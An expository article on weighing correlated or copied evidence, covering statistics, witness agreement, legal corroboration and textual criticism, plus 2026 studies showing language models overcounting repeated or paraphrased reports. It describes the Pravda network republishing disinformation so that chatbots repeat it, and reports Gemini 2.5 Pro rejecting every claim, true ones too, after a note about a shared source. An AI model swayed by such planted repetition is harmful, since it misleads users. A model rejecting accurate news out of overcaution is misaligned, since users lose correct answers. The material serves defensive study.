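Three engineers estimate the width of a crack from the same photograph. Any distortion in the photograph misleads all three, but each also makes measuring mistakes of their own, and those partly cancel out in an average. Their estimates are worth more than one and less than three. If the errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), all have the same spread, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then k reports are worth

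*k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]*

independent ones. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, derives the formula from the two kinds of error. Call the variance of the shared error σ² and the variance of each engineer's own error ν². One estimate has a total error variance of σ² + ν². The average of k estimates has σ² + ν²/k, because averaging shrinks only the second part. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the formula, with ρ equal to σ² ÷ (σ² + ν²), the photograph's share of the total.

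If the engineers all work from one photograph and it causes half the error variance in their estimates, three estimates are as informative as 1.5 independent ones, and 32 are as informative as 1.94. Adding more engineers can't raise that number past 2, because the limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from the photograph. Getting past that limit requires another photograph.

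Claims that are simply true or false need a different calculation, which *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) carries out exactly. In its model, a source forms a view that may be wrong, then issues three reports, each of which may garble that view. Every report is right 65% of the time, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1.86, but the correlation between the reports' successes varies. Because multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, the worth of three agreeing reports can be expressed as a number of independent ones.

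| Correlation | Second report adds | Third report adds | All three are worth | Their combined ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |

The formula for normal errors would give 1.88 and 1.36 in the middle rows, which is slightly too high. If two of the three reports are "yes" and the third is "no", the source is worth exactly one report at any correlation below 1.

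The simplest defence against double counting is a count-once rule, which treats all reports from one source as a single report. The rule is exactly right only when the reports are copies. Shao and colleagues calculated the error when they are not, for two sources with three reports each. The figures below are the average squared gap between each method's probability and the correct one, so smaller is better.

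| Correlation | Count all six reports | Count each source's earliest report | Count each source's majority as one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the earliest report does more harm than counting everything when the correlation is 0.3, and less when it is 0.6. Taking the majority view of each source is better than either at both levels, which suggests that much of the loss comes from throwing away the later reports unread. (An instruction to count only the earliest report helped some language models and harmed others.)

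Two reports from one source can sometimes be stronger evidence than one report from each of two sources. Suppose a crack detector has only a 10% chance of working. A working one is always right, and a broken one flashes at random a fifth of the time. If two separate detectors each flash once, the combined likelihood ratio is 2.4. If one detector flashes on both of two tries, the ratio is 3.8. A broken detector would flash twice only 4% of the time, so the second flash is a reason to think that this one works. Philosophers used to regard it as provable that more varied evidence confirms more. Claveau and Grenier credit Bovens and Hartmann, whose model also allows for doubt about the instruments, with changing the direction of that debate. Claveau extended the question to partial independence, as when two physics laboratories share some possible reasons for error. The exception requires a source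 whose reliability is in serious doubt and whose errors vary from one try to the next, since a second flash would add no evidence if broken detectors always flashed.

### Agreement on an unlikely detail

In *Bayesian Epistemology*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann imagine a search for a corpse in Tokyo. In one version, two witnesses independently point to the same house. In another, each marks a broad area on the map, and the areas overlap in a large district. The corpse was far less likely beforehand to be in the house than in the district, yet the agreement on the house is more impressive. Olsson likewise finds it more striking when two witnesses both say that Steve committed a robbery than when both say it was Steve, Martin or David.

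Agreement between two witnesses is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. Suppose witnesses are identifying a house, every house is equally likely at first, and each witness independently names the right one with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks at random among the others. A single witness is right 60% of the time, however many houses there are. With two witnesses and two houses, both witnesses are right with probability 0.36 and both name the wrong house with probability 0.16, so an agreed answer is right 69% of the time. With 101 houses, the probability that they agree on a wrong one falls to 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 100, or 0.0016, and an agreed answer is right 99.6% of the time.

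Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) discusses this as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. It assumes that mistaken witnesses would give different answers. If half of them would name the street's only boarded-up house, because people would expect to find a corpse there, two witnesses who name that house have only an 8% chance of being right. Agreement on a common misconception is likewise weak evidence, because many mistaken sources would give the same wrong answer.

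The reason a claim is improbable also matters. Olsson describes two witnesses who say that a dog died of witchcraft and two others, one of whom says it died of cancer and the other of pneumonia. The first pair agree more closely, but witchcraft is still the less probable story. A particular house in Tokyo, by contrast, is improbable only because there are so many houses. Lydia McGrew makes a similar distinction using a fair lottery, where a witness who reports the winning number loses no credibility even though any particular number was very unlikely to win. How far the effect extends is still contested. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had made a related argument about testimony in court, which Olsson criticised and Bovens, Hartmann and two colleagues defended. Olsson accepted their improvements to his model but not their defence of Cohen.

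### Corroboration and collusion in court

Some legal rules require a second source however good the first one is. The US Constitution allows a conviction for treason only on the testimony of two witnesses to the same overt act, or on a confession in open court. One witness to a secret meeting and another to a payment would not be enough, even though their likelihood ratios would multiply like any others. English law from 1696 was looser and let the two witnesses describe different acts of the same treason.

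Accomplices are the other traditional case, since they can often get leniency by blaming someone else. In California, no court may convict on an accomplice's testimony unless other evidence tends to connect the defendant with the crime, and a second accomplice can't supply that evidence. Excluding the second accomplice makes sense as a rule about independence, because people who planned a crime together may also have agreed on a story. US federal courts have no such requirement. English judges had to warn juries about relying on an accomplice's uncorroborated testimony until Parliament abolished the duty in 1994.

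Requiring a fixed number of witnesses is a crude way to measure evidence. Two independent witnesses who are each right 60% of the time have a combined likelihood ratio of 2.25, while a single witness who is right 90% of the time has a ratio of 9. The case for requiring two witnesses in treason trials is as much political as logical. A government that wants to destroy an opponent can usually find one person to swear to anything, but it is harder to find two who will swear to the same act and survive cross-examination.

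Agreement between two sources isn't enough to confirm a claim if they can talk to each other, because they can easily agree on something false. Lewis dismissed as absurd the idea that unreliable reporters would serve the truth if they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement". In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders claim to have caught her with a lover under a tree. Daniel has them separated and asks each what kind of tree it was, and they name different ones. They had agreed on the accusation, which they expected to be asked about, but honest witnesses would probably have agreed on the tree as well.

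Under Rule 615 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, either party can have witnesses kept out of the courtroom while others testify, though some people, including the parties themselves, may stay. English law recognises that witnesses can lose their independence without meaning to. In its provisions on a defendant's bad character, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 counts evidence as contaminated if knowing what others were alleging made the witness's evidence false, misleading or merely different from what it would have been.

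Even a small chance of a fault that makes every source agree limits how much their agreement can prove, however many sources there are. Suppose that in one police line-up in a hundred, a flaw in the arrangement makes every witness pick the suspect. In the other 99, each witness independently picks the suspect half the time if the suspect is guilty and a tenth of the time if the suspect is innocent.

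| Witnesses, all of whom pick the suspect | Ratio if no line-up is faulty | Ratio if one in a hundred is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 25 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 125 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 1.1 |

From the third witness on, each further identification makes guilt less probable. Ten fallible witnesses would almost never all identify the right person, so a faulty line-up becomes the better explanation for their agreement. Gunn (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found that even surprisingly low rates of such systemic failure make high confidence very difficult to reach, and that analyses of some numerical tests used in cryptography had underestimated their false-negative rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰. Under a similar-looking rule recorded in the Talmud, a defendant goes free if every judge votes to convict, but the stated reason is that no judge is left to look for grounds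 to acquit.

### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

Historians can't separate their witnesses, so they have to work out afterwards who copied whom. Langlois and Seignobos told them to count observations, not documents. Ten chronicles that descend from one lost annal are evidence of what one annalist wrote, so the historian should count them once, except where a chronicler seems to have learned something elsewhere.

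Textual critics, who reconstruct old works from surviving manuscripts, have the most developed method for finding such descent. If two manuscripts share a mistake that scribes would be unlikely to make separately, they probably got it from a common ancestor. A shared correct reading doesn't show that they are closely related, since both may have it from the author. For example, a stain on one page of a twelfth-century Oxford manuscript of the *Discourses* of the Stoic philosopher Epictetus makes several words illegible, and the other known manuscripts leave out those words or the whole passage. The simplest explanation is that the others all descend from the stained copy. If so, their agreement with it adds no evidence about the original text.

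The method has known weaknesses. Scribes often skip from one occurrence of a word to the next and omit the text in between, and two scribes can easily make the same omission independently. A careful scribe may correct an inherited mistake, which removes the evidence of descent. A scribe who copies from two manuscripts at once produces a text with no single line of ancestry.

The web has the same problem on a much larger scale. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines among the false stories that have spread from source to source. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned the reasoning about shared mistakes into an algorithm. It compares two sources on every item they both cover and calculates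 the probability that one copies from the other. The inputs are the prior probability of copying, the probability *c* that a copier takes any given value from its source, the error rate *ε* of independent sources, and the number *n* of wrong values that an item could have. Each item then multiplies the odds of copying by one of three factors:

- *1 − c + c ÷ (1 − ε)* if the sources share a true value;
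- *1 − c + cn ÷ ε* if they share a false value;
- *1 − c* if their values differ.

With the settings that Dong and colleagues used for real data (a prior of 0.2, *c* = 0.8, *ε* = 0.2 and *n* = 100), each shared correct answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared mistake by about 400, and each disagreement by 0.2. Suppose two online bookshops list the same ten books, naming the same authors for eight and different authors for two. If all eight shared answers are right, the probability of copying is 4%. If seven are right and one is wrong, it is 93%. The shared mistake outweighs the other evidence because two shops working independently that both err on a book have only a one in a hundred chance of making the same error.

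The calculation requires knowing which values are true, which is what the algorithm is meant to determine, so it alternates between estimating which values are true and estimating which sources copy. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five. The fourth and fifth copy from the third, with a few changes, so a simple majority vote gets three researchers wrong. At first the algorithm also assigns a probability of 0.87 to copying between the first and second sources, because they agree on three researchers. That probability falls to 0.18 once the provisional answers show those three shared values to be true. For the three sources that share false values, the probability stays at 0.97 or above. Discounting the copies gives the right employer for four researchers, and also estimating each source's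 accuracy gives the right employer for all five.

Copiers keep part of their vote, since they may have checked some values themselves. Suppose three sources give the same value, the probability of copying between any two is 0.4, and a copier has a 0.8 probability of having copied any particular value. The first source counts as 1 vote. The second counts as 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68, the probability that it didn't take this value from the first. The third counts as 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.46, for a total of 2.14.

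In a test on 24,364 real listings from 877 bookshops, a majority vote found the right authors for 71% of the 100 books whose covers were checked, and copy detection raised this to 83%. Copy detection is much harder to fool than a vote, but only when the copiers are careless. In a simulation with 25 honest sources, a thousand liars who copied everything from one another couldn't overturn any true value. When each liar copied only half its values and filled in the rest at random, six liars were enough to do so. The basic version also treats every wrong answer as equally likely, so it could mistake a popular misconception or an out-of-date address for copying. Dong and colleagues describe an extension for that case.

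### Many reports from one document

Language models make it cheap to produce reports that share no wording, and perhaps no mistakes, with the document they came from. An operator can have one article summarised by ten AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task with some autonomy), each in a different style, and collect the results as if they were ten opinions. In computer security, a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many. Bara applies the name to evidence. If Θ is the unknown truth, R the reports already in hand and Z a new one, then Z is an "epistemic Sybil" when

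*I(Θ; Z | R) = 0*

Here *I* is mutual information, or how much learning Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already has R. A system resists epistemic Sybils if adding one never changes its conclusion.

Whether another source adds information depends on what the reader already has. A second summary of a dam inspection report adds information if it mentions a crack that the first left out. But all the summaries together can't contain more information about the dam than the report does, unless some comes from elsewhere. That might happen with AI-written summaries, because a model asked only to paraphrase may correct the text using what it learned in training.

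Bara also proves that nobody can always recognise such copies from the reports alone. Suppose two reports, each right 70% of the time, both answer "yes" to a question with even odds. The probability that "yes" is correct is 70% if the second report is a copy of the first, and 84.5% if the two are independent. The reader sees the same two reports either way, so any single probability they assign will be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of the two cases.

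Bara had a small language model read memos about invented companies and estimate each company's revenue. A statistical program then treated each estimate as an independent report and combined them into a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. A range based on one report contained it 94% of the time, but a range based on 32 reports of the same memo did so only 26% of the time. Adding memos rather than reports raised coverage, which for 16 reports went from 40% when all came from one memo to 93% when each came from its own.

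Telling the program which reports shared a memo helped a great deal, but coverage still fell to 85% at worst because the model tended to misread a given memo the same way each time. The correlation between its reading errors was about 0.72. The formula for normal errors, applied to Bara's estimates and the memos' own inaccuracy, implies that 32 reports carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Once the program allowed for the repeated misreadings, its ranges were right 94% to 95% of the time. These results come from one small model and one kind of arithmetic task, and a model that read more accurately would have fewer errors to repeat.

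A program might try to detect common origins by comparing wording. Bara tested one that groups similar explanations and counts each group as one source. Each case had four reports, drawn from either one memo or four, and Bara replaced their explanations with stock text in either similar or varied language. The change in language shifted the program's count of sources by 1.4 on average, while the change from one memo to four shifted it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The test was deliberately unfair because the stock text had no connection with the memos, and it does not show how often wording misleads in practice.

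A long passage that appears word for word in two newspapers almost certainly has one author. But short or formulaic statements can match without copying. Two inspectors who never met may both write "no change since last visit" because nothing has changed. Different wording doesn't show that two reports are independent either, because any competent writer can reword a copied report. Even a full record of where each report came from can't prove independence, because two surveys with separate staff and separate data may both have missed the same people.

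## How language models count repeated reports

A reader who counts the three newspapers in the dam case as three witnesses will be far too sure that the owner knew of the cracks. Several experiments from 2026 show language models making the same kind of mistake, for more than one reason. Some models respond to how often a text appears, some can't detect that two reports share an origin, and at least one detects this but doesn't use it when combining the evidence.

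### Repetition against rank

*Whose Facts Win?* first measured which kinds of sources language models prefer when no report is repeated. The researchers gave 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, two tables about an invented person, building or company. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between them. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how far the model's probabilities moved. Both tables were equally plausible, so a consistent shift had to come from the sources.

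All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, with private people and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

Next, the researchers set a government agency against social media users who outnumbered it. They used three layouts to separate the number of users from the number of times their table appeared.

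| Layout | Users who agree | Copies of their table | Average change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users with a table each | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two users who share one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| One user whose table appears twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

The models were mostly responding to repeated text. The first result alone would be defensible, since two strangers who agree may be better evidence than one agency. But the same two users had little effect when they shared a table, and one user who appeared twice had nearly the full effect. In both layouts with two copies, every model switched to the social media version. People respond to repetition in a similar way. A statement seems more accurate to them after just one repetition, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

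A warning in the prompt told the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option, and that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This moved the models back towards their original ranking, but in most cases did not fully restore it.

The researchers therefore tried fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, with the small model Gemma-3-4B. A frozen copy of the model served as the teacher and saw each conflict without repetition. The student, which started out identical, saw the conflict both with and without repetition, and training pushed its answers towards the teacher's:

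*loss = 0.2 × (gap from teacher without repetition) + 0.8 × (gap from teacher with repetition)*

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student model from losing its original preferences, and the second trains it to answer as if the repeated table had appeared only once.

The training examples used only newspapers and private people as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media users. When a repeated table with no source competed with an agency's table, training reduced the effect of repetition from 45.9 to 9.55 points, or 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. Against social media users, the reduction was 78.3%, but the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points, so the training didn't simply preserve the old ranking.

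These results come from one small model that was both fine-tuned and prompted to consider credibility. The method also assumes the teacher's ranking is correct, so a model that relied on the wrong sources to begin with would learn to rely on them consistently.

Paraphrasing may persuade models even more than literal copying. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that, when nothing contradicted the evidence, models favoured one source paraphrased several times over several distinct sources. Repetition swayed them less when the documents disagreed, which suggests that searching for opposing evidence might help.

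### Reprints in the news

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched for copies among 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Its detector compared the articles by their five-word sequences and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and many articles' near-copies were missing from it.

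Of 150 linked pairs examined, 52 carried the same news agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were licensed material from elsewhere, and nine were press releases or republished articles. The other 27 were false matches on shared text such as login pages, but removing that text before the comparison left the 18.9% figure unchanged.

Metales and colleagues tested how copies affect judgement by showing four models 80 false claims about invented people, with one or more reports from invented outlets. The models had to answer "true" or "false". The table shows how many claims they accepted as true.

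| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Ten identical reports, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
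| Three identical reports and a note that they are one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three identical reports and a table of their origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

A model has no information about where an invented person was born, and the models accepted true and false claims about such people at nearly the same rates. The mistake was therefore to accept a claim more readily because other outlets had reprinted it, not to accept it at all.

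Llama 3.2 and phi4 clearly made this mistake. The answer format doesn't explain it, because when phi4 could also answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the claims with one report and only 4% of those with three copies. Llama 3.2 reacted to the number of outlets but not to repetition within one outlet, while phi4 reacted to both. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rose from 64% to 76%, which was not statistically significant. It rose to 100% when the reports were worded differently, although reworded reports can still be copies.

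Oddly, both smaller models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, and a longer prompt alone did not have this effect on phi4. Acceptance also fell when Metales and colleagues put the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News on three identical reports, from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This looks like suspicion, and a human editor might react the same way if three rival organisations published exactly the same words, but the experiment doesn't show why the models did.

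Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the note about the shared source. If three reprints count as one report, it should have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did with one report. Instead it accepted none, including the true ones. When it could answer "unsure", it did so every time. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story, so a mistaken note could make it reject accurate news. A false note saying that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance for any of the four models.

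### Removing the copies first

If a model ignores a note saying that some reports are copies, a program can remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues tested this on a system that learns continually from the news. A judge model decides which claims to accept, and a small student model trains on those. Their filter groups reports that appear to copy one another into chains and shows the judge only the earliest report in each chain.

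Finding the chains is the difficult part. The detector that compares five-word sequences caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 200 articles that phi4 had paraphrased and none of the paraphrases by Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

So they added a test for new information. A rewritten article usually keeps the names, dates and figures of the original, while a reporter who works independently tends to find another witness or another number. The test computes

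*novelty = names, figures and quotations missing from the earlier report ÷ all those in the later report*

and treats the later report as a copy if the result is below 0.4. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught just 17% of the articles that human journalists had based on the same source, because the journalists had usually added details of their own. Since the test counts names and not assertions, it would also treat "the minister denied it" as a copy of "the minister confirmed it".

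Metales and colleagues then inserted their claims into 15,084 real articles and ran both detectors on them. Each false claim came from one of four sources: a chain of reprints, ten AI rewrites, ten rewrites with invented details, or two outlets that had agreed on the lie.

| Share of claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
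| False, reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, AI rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, colluding outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The first row overstates how well the filter works, because the filter's text detector was also used to find those chains of reprints. The rows for rewrites don't have this problem. The filter also made Llama 3.2 accept true claims ten points less often, because repetition had been raising that rate too.

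The filter doesn't catch collusion between the two outlets, because neither copies the other. A program that only reads finished articles can't question their authors separately, as Daniel did with the two elders.

A simple rule can't replace the judge. In a simulation, a rule that accepted any claim after three reports let in every copied lie and only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring two separate chains still let in 57% of the copied lies. With ten copies, and a detector that catches each one 92% of the time, the chance that at least one escapes is

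*1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57*

and a single escaped copy looks like a second source. Under such a rule, a liar gains by sending more copies.

### Two papers from one trial

Dependent reports can share an origin without being copies. A clinical trial often produces several papers, such as a main report and a later analysis of one group of patients. The later paper may contain new results, but they come from the same trial. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models distinguish new results from a new trial.

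One of their cases concerns erenumab, a migraine drug. The researchers give the model the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then offer two more papers: a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of a separate trial called ARISE. In one task, they ask the model which paper adds independent evidence. In another, they start a new conversation, give the model the main STRIVE report and one of the two papers, and ask it to assess the claim and state whether the evidence includes independent corroboration.

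GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in all ten attempts for each of three such cases. But when it assessed the combined evidence, it counted the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each case. It handled exact repeats correctly in all 45 attempts. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B, showed the same inconsistency between picking the independent trial and assessing the combined evidence in some cases.

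The prompts may account for part of the gap. The comparison prompt explained that a follow-up or secondary analysis of the same study is not independent. The main prompt for the combined judgement did not, so GPT-5.5 could have taken "independent corroboration" to mean any further paper that agrees. When Krishna and colleagues added a general rule about papers from the same study in one case, the mistake disappeared in all five attempts, so GPT-5.5 could evidently apply the rule but did not do so without a reminder. The mistake is also in a label in the model's answer, which doesn't show how much the extra paper affected its confidence in the drug.

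In two later cases, Krishna and colleagues supplied study identifiers and told the models to group the papers by trial before judging. In both cases, GPT-5.5's errors fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still gave full weight to the independent trial. Ministral's errors fell from five to none in the one case where its answers were usable. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B made the mistake every time, with or without the instruction.

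Grouping reports of the same study also avoids discarding any of them. Krishna and colleagues cite the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, which tells reviewers to link reports of one study but keep the useful information from each.

### When counting once makes the answer worse

Shao and colleagues also tested the count-once rule on language models. As in their calculations, there were two sources with three reports each, and every report was right 65% of the time. Each prompt gave the prior probability, the error rates and the correlation between reports from one source, so it had an exact correct answer. The models answered once without further guidance and once with an instruction to use only each source's earliest report.

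This instruction is bad advice when the correlation is zero, because the three reports from each source then err independently, like repeated readings of a gauge with random errors. Suppose each source first says "no" and then "yes" twice. The four "yes" reports and two "no" reports give a likelihood ratio of 1.86² = 3.4 and, with even prior odds, a 78% probability of "yes". A model that follows the instruction counts only the two "no" reports and gives "yes" a probability of 22%.

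Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers within 0.1 percentage points of the correct probability in all but three of 5,952 cases. With it, they followed the rule in every case, even when the rule was wrong. The table shows how much the instruction reduced the average squared gap between a model's probability and the correct one. A negative number means the gap grew.

| Correlation between one source's reports | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
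|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.044 | about −0.023 | about −0.012 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.030 | −0.007 | +0.010 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.014 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

A squared gap of 0.044 corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. At full correlation, where the rule is correct, following it did not make the two strong models less accurate.

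Haiku 5.5 tended to give repeated reports too much weight. At full correlation, it treated three agreeing reports from one source as about 2.9 independent reports, when they were worth one. The instruction corrected this mistake, but it made Haiku's answers worse at low correlations, where its own answers were better than the rule's.

GPT-6 Luna gained for a different reason. It often ignored the reports and answered with the prior probability, and the instruction made it respond to them more sensibly, even though it rarely followed the rule. At zero correlation, its answer matched the rule's in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the prior. Whether a model follows an instruction is therefore a poor test of whether the instruction helps.

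Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, telling the model that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid counting too much or too little. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models, with a worst result of −0.0002. But it helped less where the stricter rule was right, improving Haiku's answers at full correlation by only 0.003.

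The near-perfect answers from Opus and Sol relied on exact figures for dependence in the prompt, which readers almost never have. When Shao and colleagues replaced those figures with a verbal description, Opus came within 0.1 points of the full-information answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 before. Nobody could calculate the exact answer from a description, so the drop is not a failure of reasoning.

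### Who has to find the shared origin

The four studies used different models and tasks, so they can't be combined into one ranking. But their results make more sense together when arranged by the information included in the prompt.

| Study | Information about origins | Weaker models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whose Facts Win?* | The same username on both copies | Repetition swayed all 13 | None in the study |
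| Metales and colleagues | Nothing, a note or a table | phi4 ignored the note and the table; Llama 3.2 responded to the table | Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected nearly everything with a note or a table |
| Krishna and colleagues | Source details that the model had to connect | Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B erred even with grouping | GPT-5.5 erred until told to group by trial |
| Shao and colleagues | Source labels and exact error rates | Haiku 5.5 overcounted; Luna stayed near the prior | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exact |

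Stronger models make much better use of information about where reports came from when it is explicit. This fits GPT-5.4's behaviour in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, where it nearly ignored a second messenger with the same original record. Strength helps less when the model has to notice that reports share an origin and decide that this matters, as GPT-5.5's results show. None of the four studies tested whether the strongest current models can work out how many sources are behind a set of unlabelled rewrites, which is the problem they would face on the web.

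For weaker models, removing copied reports seems safer than explaining that they are copies. Removing them helped phi4 far more than adding a note did, and *Whose Facts Win?* needed training to get a result that its prompt failed to produce. For a model that already weighs dependence correctly, removing copies could discard useful detail.

Telling a model where reports came from also creates a new way to mislead it, since someone may only need to label one report as five to make it look like five. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, kept the content fixed and changed only how the prompt grouped the records. Wrongly splitting related records into separate groups added 10 to 33 percentage points of weight, and wrongly merging separate ones removed 9 to 32. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a claimed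 origin changes the weight of evidence even when nothing confirms the claim.

### The Pravda network

The best-known real case of mass repetition is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that the network was filling the web with these stories so that AI models would repeat them. Armenian fact-checkers Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) call this technique "LLM grooming" in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*.

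In a 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by the Russian disinformation network Pravda, and the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. The Czech bloggers Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka republished this figure in November 2026 in *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence*, although the audit tested models as old as GPT-4o. A reader who took their post for a new finding would count one test twice.

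Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the idea of grooming in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In their small test, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated false claims, and 8% referred to the network's sites. They argued that such references appear mainly when reliable sources have published little on a subject, a gap known as a data void. A chatbot that searches for an obscure rumour may find only the sites that spread it.

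More recent audits concern Russian disinformation in general, and their rates vary widely:

- According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. About one in six answers supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% refuted them.
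- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of 128 relevant answers each. GDI, a group that monitors disinformation, deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage.
- Hovhannisyan and colleagues asked four chatbots whether internationally renowned artists had criticised Armenia's prime minister, after faked videos had shown rock stars doing so. The chatbots said yes in 11 of 24 answers.

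The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard and GDI looked for claims or subjects on which they expected chatbots to fail, so their percentages don't measure how often chatbots answer ordinary questions falsely. The audits also count different things, since GDI included contested claims as well as false ones. The rise from 33% to 70% is therefore not evidence that chatbots have become worse.

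None of these audits varied the number of copies, so they can't show whether repetition caused the false answers. If repetition is the cause, a filter that shows one report per chain should help. But in a data void, the filter would still leave one false article with nothing to contradict it, and in the experiment with invented people, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a single report 93% of the time.

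## Source weighing in retrieval and fact-checking systems

Developers can put programs around a language model, such as a filter that removes copied reports, to make up for its weak judgement of sources. In retrieval-augmented generation, source quality can affect the result at every step, from the choice of documents to the final answer.

| Step | How source quality can enter | In the dam dispute |
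|---|---|---|
| Choosing the collection | Leave out poor sources | Include inspection records and newspapers but no anonymous forums |
| Ranking | Move better sources up the search results | Put the engineer's note above the rival's accusation |
| Reading | Show the model facts about each source | Tell the model that the accuser is a competitor |
| Combining | Give better sources more votes | Count the note for more than the wire story |
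| Answering | Tell the user that sources disagree | Mention the owner's denial as well as the note |

Every one of these steps requires a judgement about the sources, and systems differ mainly in where they get it.

### Estimating truth and accuracy together

Most websites have no published track record. Truth discovery tries to work one out from the websites' own disagreements. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe it as combining conflicting information from many sources while estimating how reliable each source is. The idea is circular, because a source is accurate if its claims are true, and a claim is probably true if accurate sources make it. A program can still make progress by starting from a guess:

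1. Give every source the same accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. For each question, add up the sources' weighted votes for each answer and turn the totals into probabilities.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

The weight of a vote comes from the likelihood ratio. Suppose a question has one true answer and *n* possible false ones. A source with accuracy *A* gives the true answer with probability *A* and any particular false answer with probability (1 − *A*) ÷ *n*. Its report therefore favours the answer it gives over any other by *nA* ÷ (1 − *A*) to 1. Taking the logarithm, so that independent votes can be added, gives each source's vote the weight

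*ln[nA ÷ (1 − A)]*

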